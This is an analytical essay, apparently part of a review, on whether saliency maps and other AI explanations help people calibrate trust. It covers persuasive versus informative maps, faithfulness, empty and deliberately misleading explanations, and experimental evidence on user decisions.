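| Informative map | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The persuasive map scores higher if trust means acceptance (94 to 76), but the informative map scores higher on correct decisions (88 to 78). Users of the informative map accept four fewer right answers than users of the persuasive map, but also 14 fewer wrong ones.

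Users still make more correct decisions with the persuasive map than with no map, 78 compared with 70, but only because they accept more answers and most of the answers are right. Users who accepted every answer would make 80 correct decisions. The persuasive map makes users worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a map, they accept 75% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. With the persuasive map, they accept 95% and 90%, a difference of 5 points. With the informative map, the difference is 70 points.

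An overall score for appropriate reliance can therefore rise even when people's judgement does not improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised this score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the system became less accurate, the persuasive map would soon do harm. For a system that is right with probability $q$, the share of correct decisions is

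$$0.95q + 0.10(1-q)$$

with the persuasive map and

$$0.75q + 0.50(1-q)$$

with no map. The two are equal at $q = 2/3$. If the system were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, users would make 44 correct decisions with the persuasive map, 60 with no map and 84 with the informative one. A developer who tested the persuasive map on an accurate system would get no warning of this from the count of correct decisions.

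The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake also matters. Compared with no map, the persuasive map leads users to reject 16 fewer right answers but accept 8 more wrong ones. It is worse than no map if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a loan officer, if a default costs the lender much more than a lost customer. The informative map reduces both kinds of mistake, so it is better than no map however harmful each kind is.

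### Whether calibrated trust requires a faithful map

The example doesn't specify whether the informative map is faithful. To see when that matters, suppose a sound classifier recognises ships by their shape and a flawed one recognises them by the water. A user who takes the map at face value trusts a classifier whose map marks the ship and distrusts one whose map marks the water.

| | Faithful map | Misleading map |
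|---|---|---|
| Sound model | Marks the ship; the user rightly trusts the model | Marks the water; the user wrongly distrusts the model |
| Flawed model | Marks the water; the user rightly distrusts the model | Marks the ship; the user wrongly trusts the model |

The user judges both models correctly if the map is faithful and incorrectly if it is misleading. Dembinsky and colleagues are more pessimistic. They hold that judging by looks leads to the right conclusion only when the model is sound and the explanation is correct. They seem to reason that people can't tell whether an odd map comes from a bad model or a bad explanation. A user who blamed the saliency method for marking the water would go on trusting the flawed classifier.

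A more faithful method gives users better grounds for distrusting a classifier, because a smaller share of its odd maps are false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 classifiers are flawed and the method produces misleading maps for 20% of each group, flawed and sound. It then marks the water for 80 flawed classifiers and 180 sound ones, so 69% of the alarms are false. If the rate is only 5%, it marks the water for 95 flawed classifiers and 45 sound ones, and 32% of the alarms are false.

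An unfaithful method can also lead to the right amount of trust by luck. The edge detector draws the ship's outline whatever the classifier does. A user who sees the outline will rightly trust a sound classifier, but would have trusted a flawed one just as much. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, because the model's trustworthiness doesn't cause it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

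Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose a test for warranted trust:

1. Measure how much users trust the model.
2. Make the model better or worse, for example by damaging it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted.

An experimenter could test the edge detector by replacing the reliable classifier with the flawed one and showing users the same photographs. The maps wouldn't change, because an edge detector uses only the photograph, so they couldn't cause any change in trust. The experimenter should use photographs that both classifiers label correctly, because users who notice mistakes might lose trust whatever the maps look like.

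A faithful map may not be enough when the user is deciding whether to accept a single answer rather than judging a whole model. Suppose a model relies on the right part of a breast scan but classifies a benign lesion as malignant. A faithful map marks the lesion, just as it would if the answer were right. A radiologist who accepts the answer because the map marks the right place is accepting a wrong answer, despite having read the map correctly.

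An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. If the informative map in the hundred cases worked like this, we could not tell from its 88 correct decisions.

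Such a system would have to detect when the model was wrong, and a program that could detect this could correct the answer instead. Weaker versions are realistic, though. A map might look blurred when the model has low confidence and sharp when it has high confidence. If confident answers are more often right, such a map would help users decide which answers to accept, even if it highlighted the wrong words.

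Intrinsic trust does require faithfulness, because it rests on the model's true reasoning. Any use of the map beyond accepting or rejecting an answer also requires it. For example, a developer who believes a misleading map may remove the wrong words from the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasons, and they suggest that this may be the worst case.

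### What users can and cannot judge

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. They argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already have to understand the model, so they wouldn't need the explanation. People who say that a map looks right are therefore judging its plausibility. Better decisions by users don't prove that a map is faithful either, as the punctuation example shows.

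This seems right about people's opinions of maps, except when researchers partly know how a model works, as with models that have planted shortcuts. People can also take part in a test without giving an opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe a method in which people see the input and the explanation and try to work out the model's decision, and researchers compare their answers with what the model decided. Such a test still depends on how well people reason, so a poor result might be due to either the map or its readers.

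The opposing position is that a faithful map fails if nobody can use it. Hoffman and colleagues hold that whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and needs. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also hold that an explanation's success depends on the user and the context. A list of 600 exact scores for one hospital patient might pass every test of faithfulness and still be useless to a doctor with two minutes to decide on treatment. Even Bastings and Filippova, who insist on faithfulness for developers, accept that other users may need something else. They cite an experiment in which attention weights trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

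The two positions are compatible if developers test faithfulness and usefulness separately. They can test whether a map reflects the model without asking anyone's opinion, then test whether people make better decisions with it. A good result on the second test can't make up for a bad one on the first, because users who do well with a map may still be wrong about the model's reasons. If the map is meant to help people decide, it also has to pass the second test.

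An unfaithful map is hard to judge when it helps people accept the right answers. Rejecting it altogether would lose the benefit of fewer wrong diagnoses, but presenting it as the model's reasons would give users false beliefs about the model. The developer should find out what makes the map helpful and show that directly. If it only reflects the model's confidence, a "low confidence" label would help users decide without misleading them about which words or pixels mattered.

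## What experiments show about saliency maps and user trust

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME and ran one of the first tests of whether saliency maps help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it predicted "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's maps.

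The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. This is a good result for the maps, since the classifier didn't deserve trust. But every student saw the maps, so we can't tell how many would have spotted the snow on a second look without them. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the maps would have made them suspicious of any model.

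Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues partly answers the second objection, because it included a better model. They took the classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and trained a second version without many of those words. The original was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a separate dataset about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse version. Crowd workers saw explanations from both versions side by side and chose the version they expected to do better in the real world. Each way of producing and selecting the explanations was tested with 100 workers, and in every case they were good at picking the better version.

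Crowd workers could also improve the worse classifier. They marked words that seemed irrelevant, Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, and new workers repeated the process. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, the classifier was more accurate on the religion dataset. In all these cases, the model relied on something that any reader could recognise as irrelevant once the map highlighted it.

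### Trust with and without maps

Later experiments compared people who saw maps with people who didn't. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly assigned 180 psychology students to nine groups. All the students first saw photographs of birds with a classifier's predictions. One group saw nothing else, five also saw saliency maps (from LIME, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and a forerunner of Grad-CAM), and three also saw other kinds of explanation. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for saliency maps in general, and most of these maps don't involve attention weights.

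The students then predicted where the classifier would succeed or fail. "Justified positive trust" is the share of the classifier's correct answers that a student expected to be correct, and "justified negative trust" is the share of its wrong answers that the student expected to be wrong. Akula and Zhu call the combination "reliance", though it is close to calibrated trust. None of the five saliency methods differed significantly from no explanation. Two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the saliency maps. Concept explanations show, for example, how much stripes matter for recognising a zebra, and counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for the classifier to give another answer.

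Akula and Zhu also showed students three networks of different quality and asked how reliable each was. They used only images that all three networks had classified correctly, so students couldn't identify the weaker networks by their mistakes. Students with saliency maps again did no better than students without explanations. *CX-ToM* (2021) had reported a similar result with 120 students, but it came from the same research group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

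A group of 20 students is too small to rule out a modest effect, however. The number of people needed per group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 per group, $d$ has to be about 0.9, which is a very large effect. Akula and Zhu don't report test statistics for the comparison with no explanation, so we can't tell how large a benefit their data would still allow.

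Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a significant positive correlation of about 0.2 between trust and explainability in general, not just saliency maps. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, it would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment with 20 people per group would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time, so the null result for maps doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analysis.

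The 90 studies cover many kinds of explanation, and their results varied much more than chance would explain. A review by Rong and colleagues, cited in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), also found mixed results. Some of the studies it reviewed compared explanations with no explanation or a random one, and only about half of those found a positive effect on trust.

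Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations lowered people's self-reported trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. Yet people were more willing to accept its predictions with faithful explanations than with none. For a classifier that was almost always wrong, explanations made no difference to either measure.

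The drop in self-reported trust in the good classifier is also relevant to the wolf and husky experiment, because it shows that explanations can make people more sceptical of a model that deserves their trust.

Specialists may react differently from students and crowd workers. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested a system that helps experts find brief arousals in sleep recordings. The experts' average trust rating was 7.3 for the system without explanations, 8.8 for the system with them, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. Several wrote that the explanations had helped in uncertain cases. But one participant who commented enthusiastically performed below average, which the study describes as misplaced trust. Average trust ratings don't measure whether each participant's trust was well founded.

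### Empty explanations

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether people trust a system more when it gives an explanation, even an empty one. The idea comes from social psychology, where people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information. Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to real ones. But with about ten people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.25 standard deviations, so the two kinds of explanation could still differ considerably in their effect on trust.

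*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a similar result for satisfaction. The 189 American participants had to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the state pension, in a series of invented cases. In ten practice cases, all three groups of 63 learned the right answer after choosing. One group also got an explanation with useful information about the underlying calculation, and another got a text that looked like an explanation but contained no new information. Everyone then solved ten more cases without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

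People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. But people given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given empty ones ($p = 0.0025$), and earned larger bonuses than either other group. People given empty explanations did no better than people given none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, because the difference in bonuses was significant ($p = 0.04$) but the difference in errors was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$). The explanations were written advice rather than saliency maps, and the experiment measured satisfaction rather than trust. Still, it shows that a developer who tests an explanation only with a satisfaction questionnaire may not notice that it is empty.

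A random map is the saliency-map version of an empty explanation, and experiments with random maps have given three different results. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to recognise deceptive texts with the help of a classifier. They followed its predictions more often when the words that influenced those predictions were highlighted. Highlighting the same number of random words also produced a significant increase.

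In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed the age of a person in a photograph after seeing a model's guess. Some also saw an integrated-gradients map of that model. Others saw a map of a flawed model, which often marked the background as well as the face, and others saw a map that did not depend on the photograph. None of these maps significantly changed people's accuracy or their trust in the model.

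In the third experiment, reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with heatmaps that either made sense to a human or didn't. People who saw the meaningless heatmaps significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although they could observe how often it was right.

One possible reason is that an empty explanation works only if readers don't notice that it is empty. Most people can see that a heatmap over a bare patch of wall is irrelevant to an object in the foreground. It is harder to see that "room" and "stayed" are irrelevant to whether a text is deceptive, because few people know what gives a deceptive text away. If this is right, unfaithful maps are more likely to mislead people in tasks where they need help than in tasks they already understand. But the three experiments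 differ in many other ways, and none tested this idea.

There is some evidence against another prediction of this explanation, that unfaithful but plausible maps are the most persuasive. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People who saw an AI's prediction with a "bogus" explanation, which was plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and people tended to stick to their own intuition. A plausible explanation gives people something to disagree with, especially on a subject like pop songs, where most people already have opinions.

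### Explanations built to mislead

An explanation can also raise trust by leaving out what people would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it predicts whether a defendant would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

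They also produced three explanations of this model, each a short list of if-then rules. Forty-one of the students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court record appear | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
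| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, but a difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is hard to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

All three explanations gave the same answer as the model for at least 97% of defendants, so they were nearly perfect by this measure of faithfulness. Rules can reproduce almost all the model's answers without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant, such as a postcode, can stand in for it.

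A measure that only compares outputs can't detect this kind of omission, but a faithfulness test that changes only each defendant's recorded race could. The model's answer would sometimes change, and the misleading rules would never predict that. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, for example by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. Saliency maps differ from rule lists, but a saliency method that fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one can also substitute one correlated feature for another.

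### Whether people make better decisions

Trust matters mainly because it affects decisions, and there is more evidence about decisions than about trust. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between given options, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The meta-analysis compares different tasks using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

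| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only scores or weights for features | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, only examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

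Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice, not the explanations. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means about one more correct decision in 110. A randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than one without them only about 52.5% of the time. Saliency maps belong to the type in the third row, which has the largest effect of the three, but the differences between the types were not significant.

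The overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. In the experiments with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Single experiments are almost never that large, which helps explain why they so often disagree.

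Higher accuracy may also mean only that people accepted more of the advice, as with the persuasive map in the hundred cases. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

For images, Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with HIVE, a procedure for testing visual explanations on people. Participants tended to believe a prediction was correct when they saw an explanation of it, even if the prediction was wrong. Kares and colleagues note that people in that study did better than chance with Grad-CAM, so the maps contained some usable information, but beating chance is a low standard.

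Experiments have also tested whether people who have studied a model's saliency maps can predict what it will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that maps from relevance propagation helped people learn some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers for new images. According to Kares and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for only one of three classifiers.

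*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) concludes that saliency maps are enough to reveal a bias in simple cases but are of little use to people in complex ones, which fits most of these results. One reason Fel suggests is that a map shows which part of an image the model relied on but not which feature of that part it used. In the wolf and husky photographs, the location reveals the flaw because a patch of snow is obviously not a wolf. In a photograph of a bird, however, a reliable classifier might use the wing's pattern while a flawed one uses its colour. Even if their maps were faithful, they would be nearly identical, so nobody could use them to tell which classifier to trust. The better results that Akula and Zhu report for concept-based explanations are consistent with this.

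### Faithfulness scores and what people learn

Kares and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues found no association between faithfulness scores and how well people could anticipate a classifier's answers. If more faithful maps did lead to better judgements, developers could choose the method with the best faithfulness score and save the expense of experiments with people. The 2025 experiment by Kares and colleagues covers more measures and computes the scores on the same maps it shows to people.

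The analysis covers 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each assigned to one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive signals and mostly highlights edges. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with their maps, estimated how often the classifier, ResNet50, recognised that kind of object, and judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and their trust from 1 to 5.

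Users gave the three methods nearly the same ratings, but those who saw Grad-CAM maps learned more about the classifier. Trust in the maps averaged 3.35 for Grad-CAM, and the other two methods were within 0.06 of that. Trust in the classifier and satisfaction didn't differ significantly either, although the confidence intervals for trust include differences of up to about 0.4 points. With Grad-CAM, users' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Grad-CAM users also made fewer mistakes than LIME users about single photographs (37% against about 40%).

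The experiment had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether even Grad-CAM helped. Someone who marked every photograph as correctly classified would be wrong only as often as the classifier was, which could be less than 37% of the time for an accurate classifier.

Kares and colleagues then calculated several scores for the maps and checked whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better when the maps scored better. The table omits their two measures of how concise a map is. In the table, "better" means people's estimates were significantly more accurate for objects whose maps scored better, and "worse" means they were significantly less accurate.

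| Measure | Method with the best score | Grad-CAM users | Guided backpropagation users | LIME users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (faithfulness) | Grad-CAM | No clear link | No clear link | Worse |
| Deletion (faithfulness) | Guided backpropagation | No clear link | Better | Better |
| Monotonicity (faithfulness) | Guided backpropagation | No clear link | Worse | No clear link |
| Low sensitivity to small input changes (continuity) | LIME | Worse | No clear link | Worse |
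| Overlap with the object (plausibility) | Guided backpropagation | Better | Better | No clear link |

Monotonicity measures whether the model's confidence rises in line with the saliency scores as pixels are added back to the image. Of the nine results for faithfulness, two are in the expected direction, two are in the opposite direction and five show no clear link. Guided backpropagation scores best on two of the three faithfulness measures, but people learned more from Grad-CAM. A developer relying on these scores would probably have chosen the wrong method for these users.

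More surprisingly, for Grad-CAM and LIME, people's estimates were better for objects whose maps had lower continuity, meaning that they changed more when the image changed slightly. Kares and colleagues suggest that a sensitive map may help people judge how the method reacts to small changes. But participants never saw the slightly changed images, so it is unclear how they could have noticed this sensitivity. Alternatively, the maps may have been less stable for objects whose accuracy was easier to guess for other reasons.

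The experiment can't rule out such coincidences, because it included only 12 kinds of object. A method has only one average score per kind of object on each measure, so each result rests on 12 scores, however many people took part. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not for other differences between the kinds of object, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. I would put little weight on any single cell of the table. The broader finding that good scores don't reliably identify the most helpful maps is better supported, since it agrees with the results of Colin and colleagues.

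Faithfulness may still matter to users. Different measures of faithfulness often rank the same maps differently, so they can't all predict how much people learn. A faithful map may also contain the right information in a form that people can't use. Kares and colleagues tested whether people could estimate a model's accuracy, but a map that correctly shows which pixels drove one answer doesn't directly show how often the model is right.

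Of the measures in the table, only deletion and overlap with the object were associated with better estimates for two methods and worse ones for none. But Kares and colleagues cite two other studies, including the one with HIVE, which found that overlap doesn't predict how well people can judge whether an answer is correct. Choosing maps for their overlap would also favour those that look right, like the edge detector's.

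Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded where people looked in pictures and trained a saliency method to produce similar maps. For image classifiers, the new maps were more plausible but less faithful to the model. For models that find cars and people in street scenes, they were both more plausible and more faithful, because the ordinary gradient maps were so poor that even the record of people's eye movements was generally more faithful. Making maps more plausible can therefore reduce faithfulness but doesn't always, so developers have to measure both.

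### How people read a map

People can also misread a faithful map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff and colleagues showed crowd workers English and German sentences with words highlighted according to their saliency, and asked how important each word had been to the model. The colours already showed each word's importance, but people's ratings also depended on irrelevant properties such as word length.

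In "Never dull", the two words could therefore seem unequally important just because one is longer, even if they had the same score and shade. Faithfulness tests can't detect this problem because they use the scores, not the reader's impression of them. Schuff and colleagues tried adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected misreading, and replacing the highlighting with bar charts. Both methods reduced some of the distortions. A bar chart takes up more space than highlighted text, which matters much more for a 200-word review than for two words.

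People can also overestimate how well they understand a system. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had seen explanations of single predictions rated their understanding of the whole system highly, then lowered their rating after a test of that understanding. This is another reason to test people's predictions and decisions instead of asking whether an explanation made sense to them. A short test before people start using a system might also correct their overconfidence.

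### Slow, varying and conflicting maps

None of the experiments above tested whether people trust a system less when its maps take a minute to appear, change from run to run or contradict one another. They compared kinds of explanation, and participants saw finished maps from one method at a time. The radiologist interviewed for Saliency Cards worried about maps that vary, but one person's expectation is weak evidence of how radiologists would behave.

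A few results bear indirectly on whether inconsistency affects trust. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, maps from guided backpropagation were almost twice as sensitive to small changes in the image as those from the other two methods (1.67 against about 0.9), but people trusted all three about equally. LIME draws random samples, so its maps can differ between runs, yet its users trusted it as much as other users trusted the other two methods. The most likely reason is that nobody saw two maps of the same photograph. Someone who sees only one map can't tell that another run would have produced a different one, so inconsistency can affect trust only if the software shows it to users.

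*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the question. In its experiment, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from the same kind of image classifier trained in three ways, two of them designed to resist small changes in the input. For each map, the students said whether it made them trust the classification. But they judged how single maps looked, not how much a map varied, and the maps came from different classifiers, so a higher rating could reflect a cleaner picture rather than a preference for stability.

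A loss of trust also may not be justified. Suppose a reliable model reads an X-ray correctly, but two runs of LIME highlight different areas. The doctor should trust the map less. If the doctor trusts the diagnosis less instead, showing both maps has made their trust in the model worse calibrated. Hiding the variation would avoid this mistake but leave the doctor with too much trust in the map. An experiment on inconsistency therefore has to measure trust in the map and in the model separately, as Kares and colleagues did.

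Delay might work differently, because people can decide not to wait. A doctor who ignores a slow map is in the same position as one who never had it. If explanations help as little on average as the meta-analysis by Haag suggests, people lose little on average by ignoring them. They would lose more in cases like the wolves and huskies, where the map reveals a flaw they might otherwise miss. Someone looking for such flaws may also be more willing to wait than a doctor with a patient in the room.

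These effects would not be hard to test, because researchers could adapt the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations from language models. The study randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. It asked participants whether the AI's answer was correct and how much they trusted the system, and offered a bonus to encourage careful judgements. An experiment on saliency maps could use the same questions and vary only whether a map appears at once or after 30 seconds, whether a second run matches the first, and whether another method's map matches both. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two conditions, it would need about 390 people in each.
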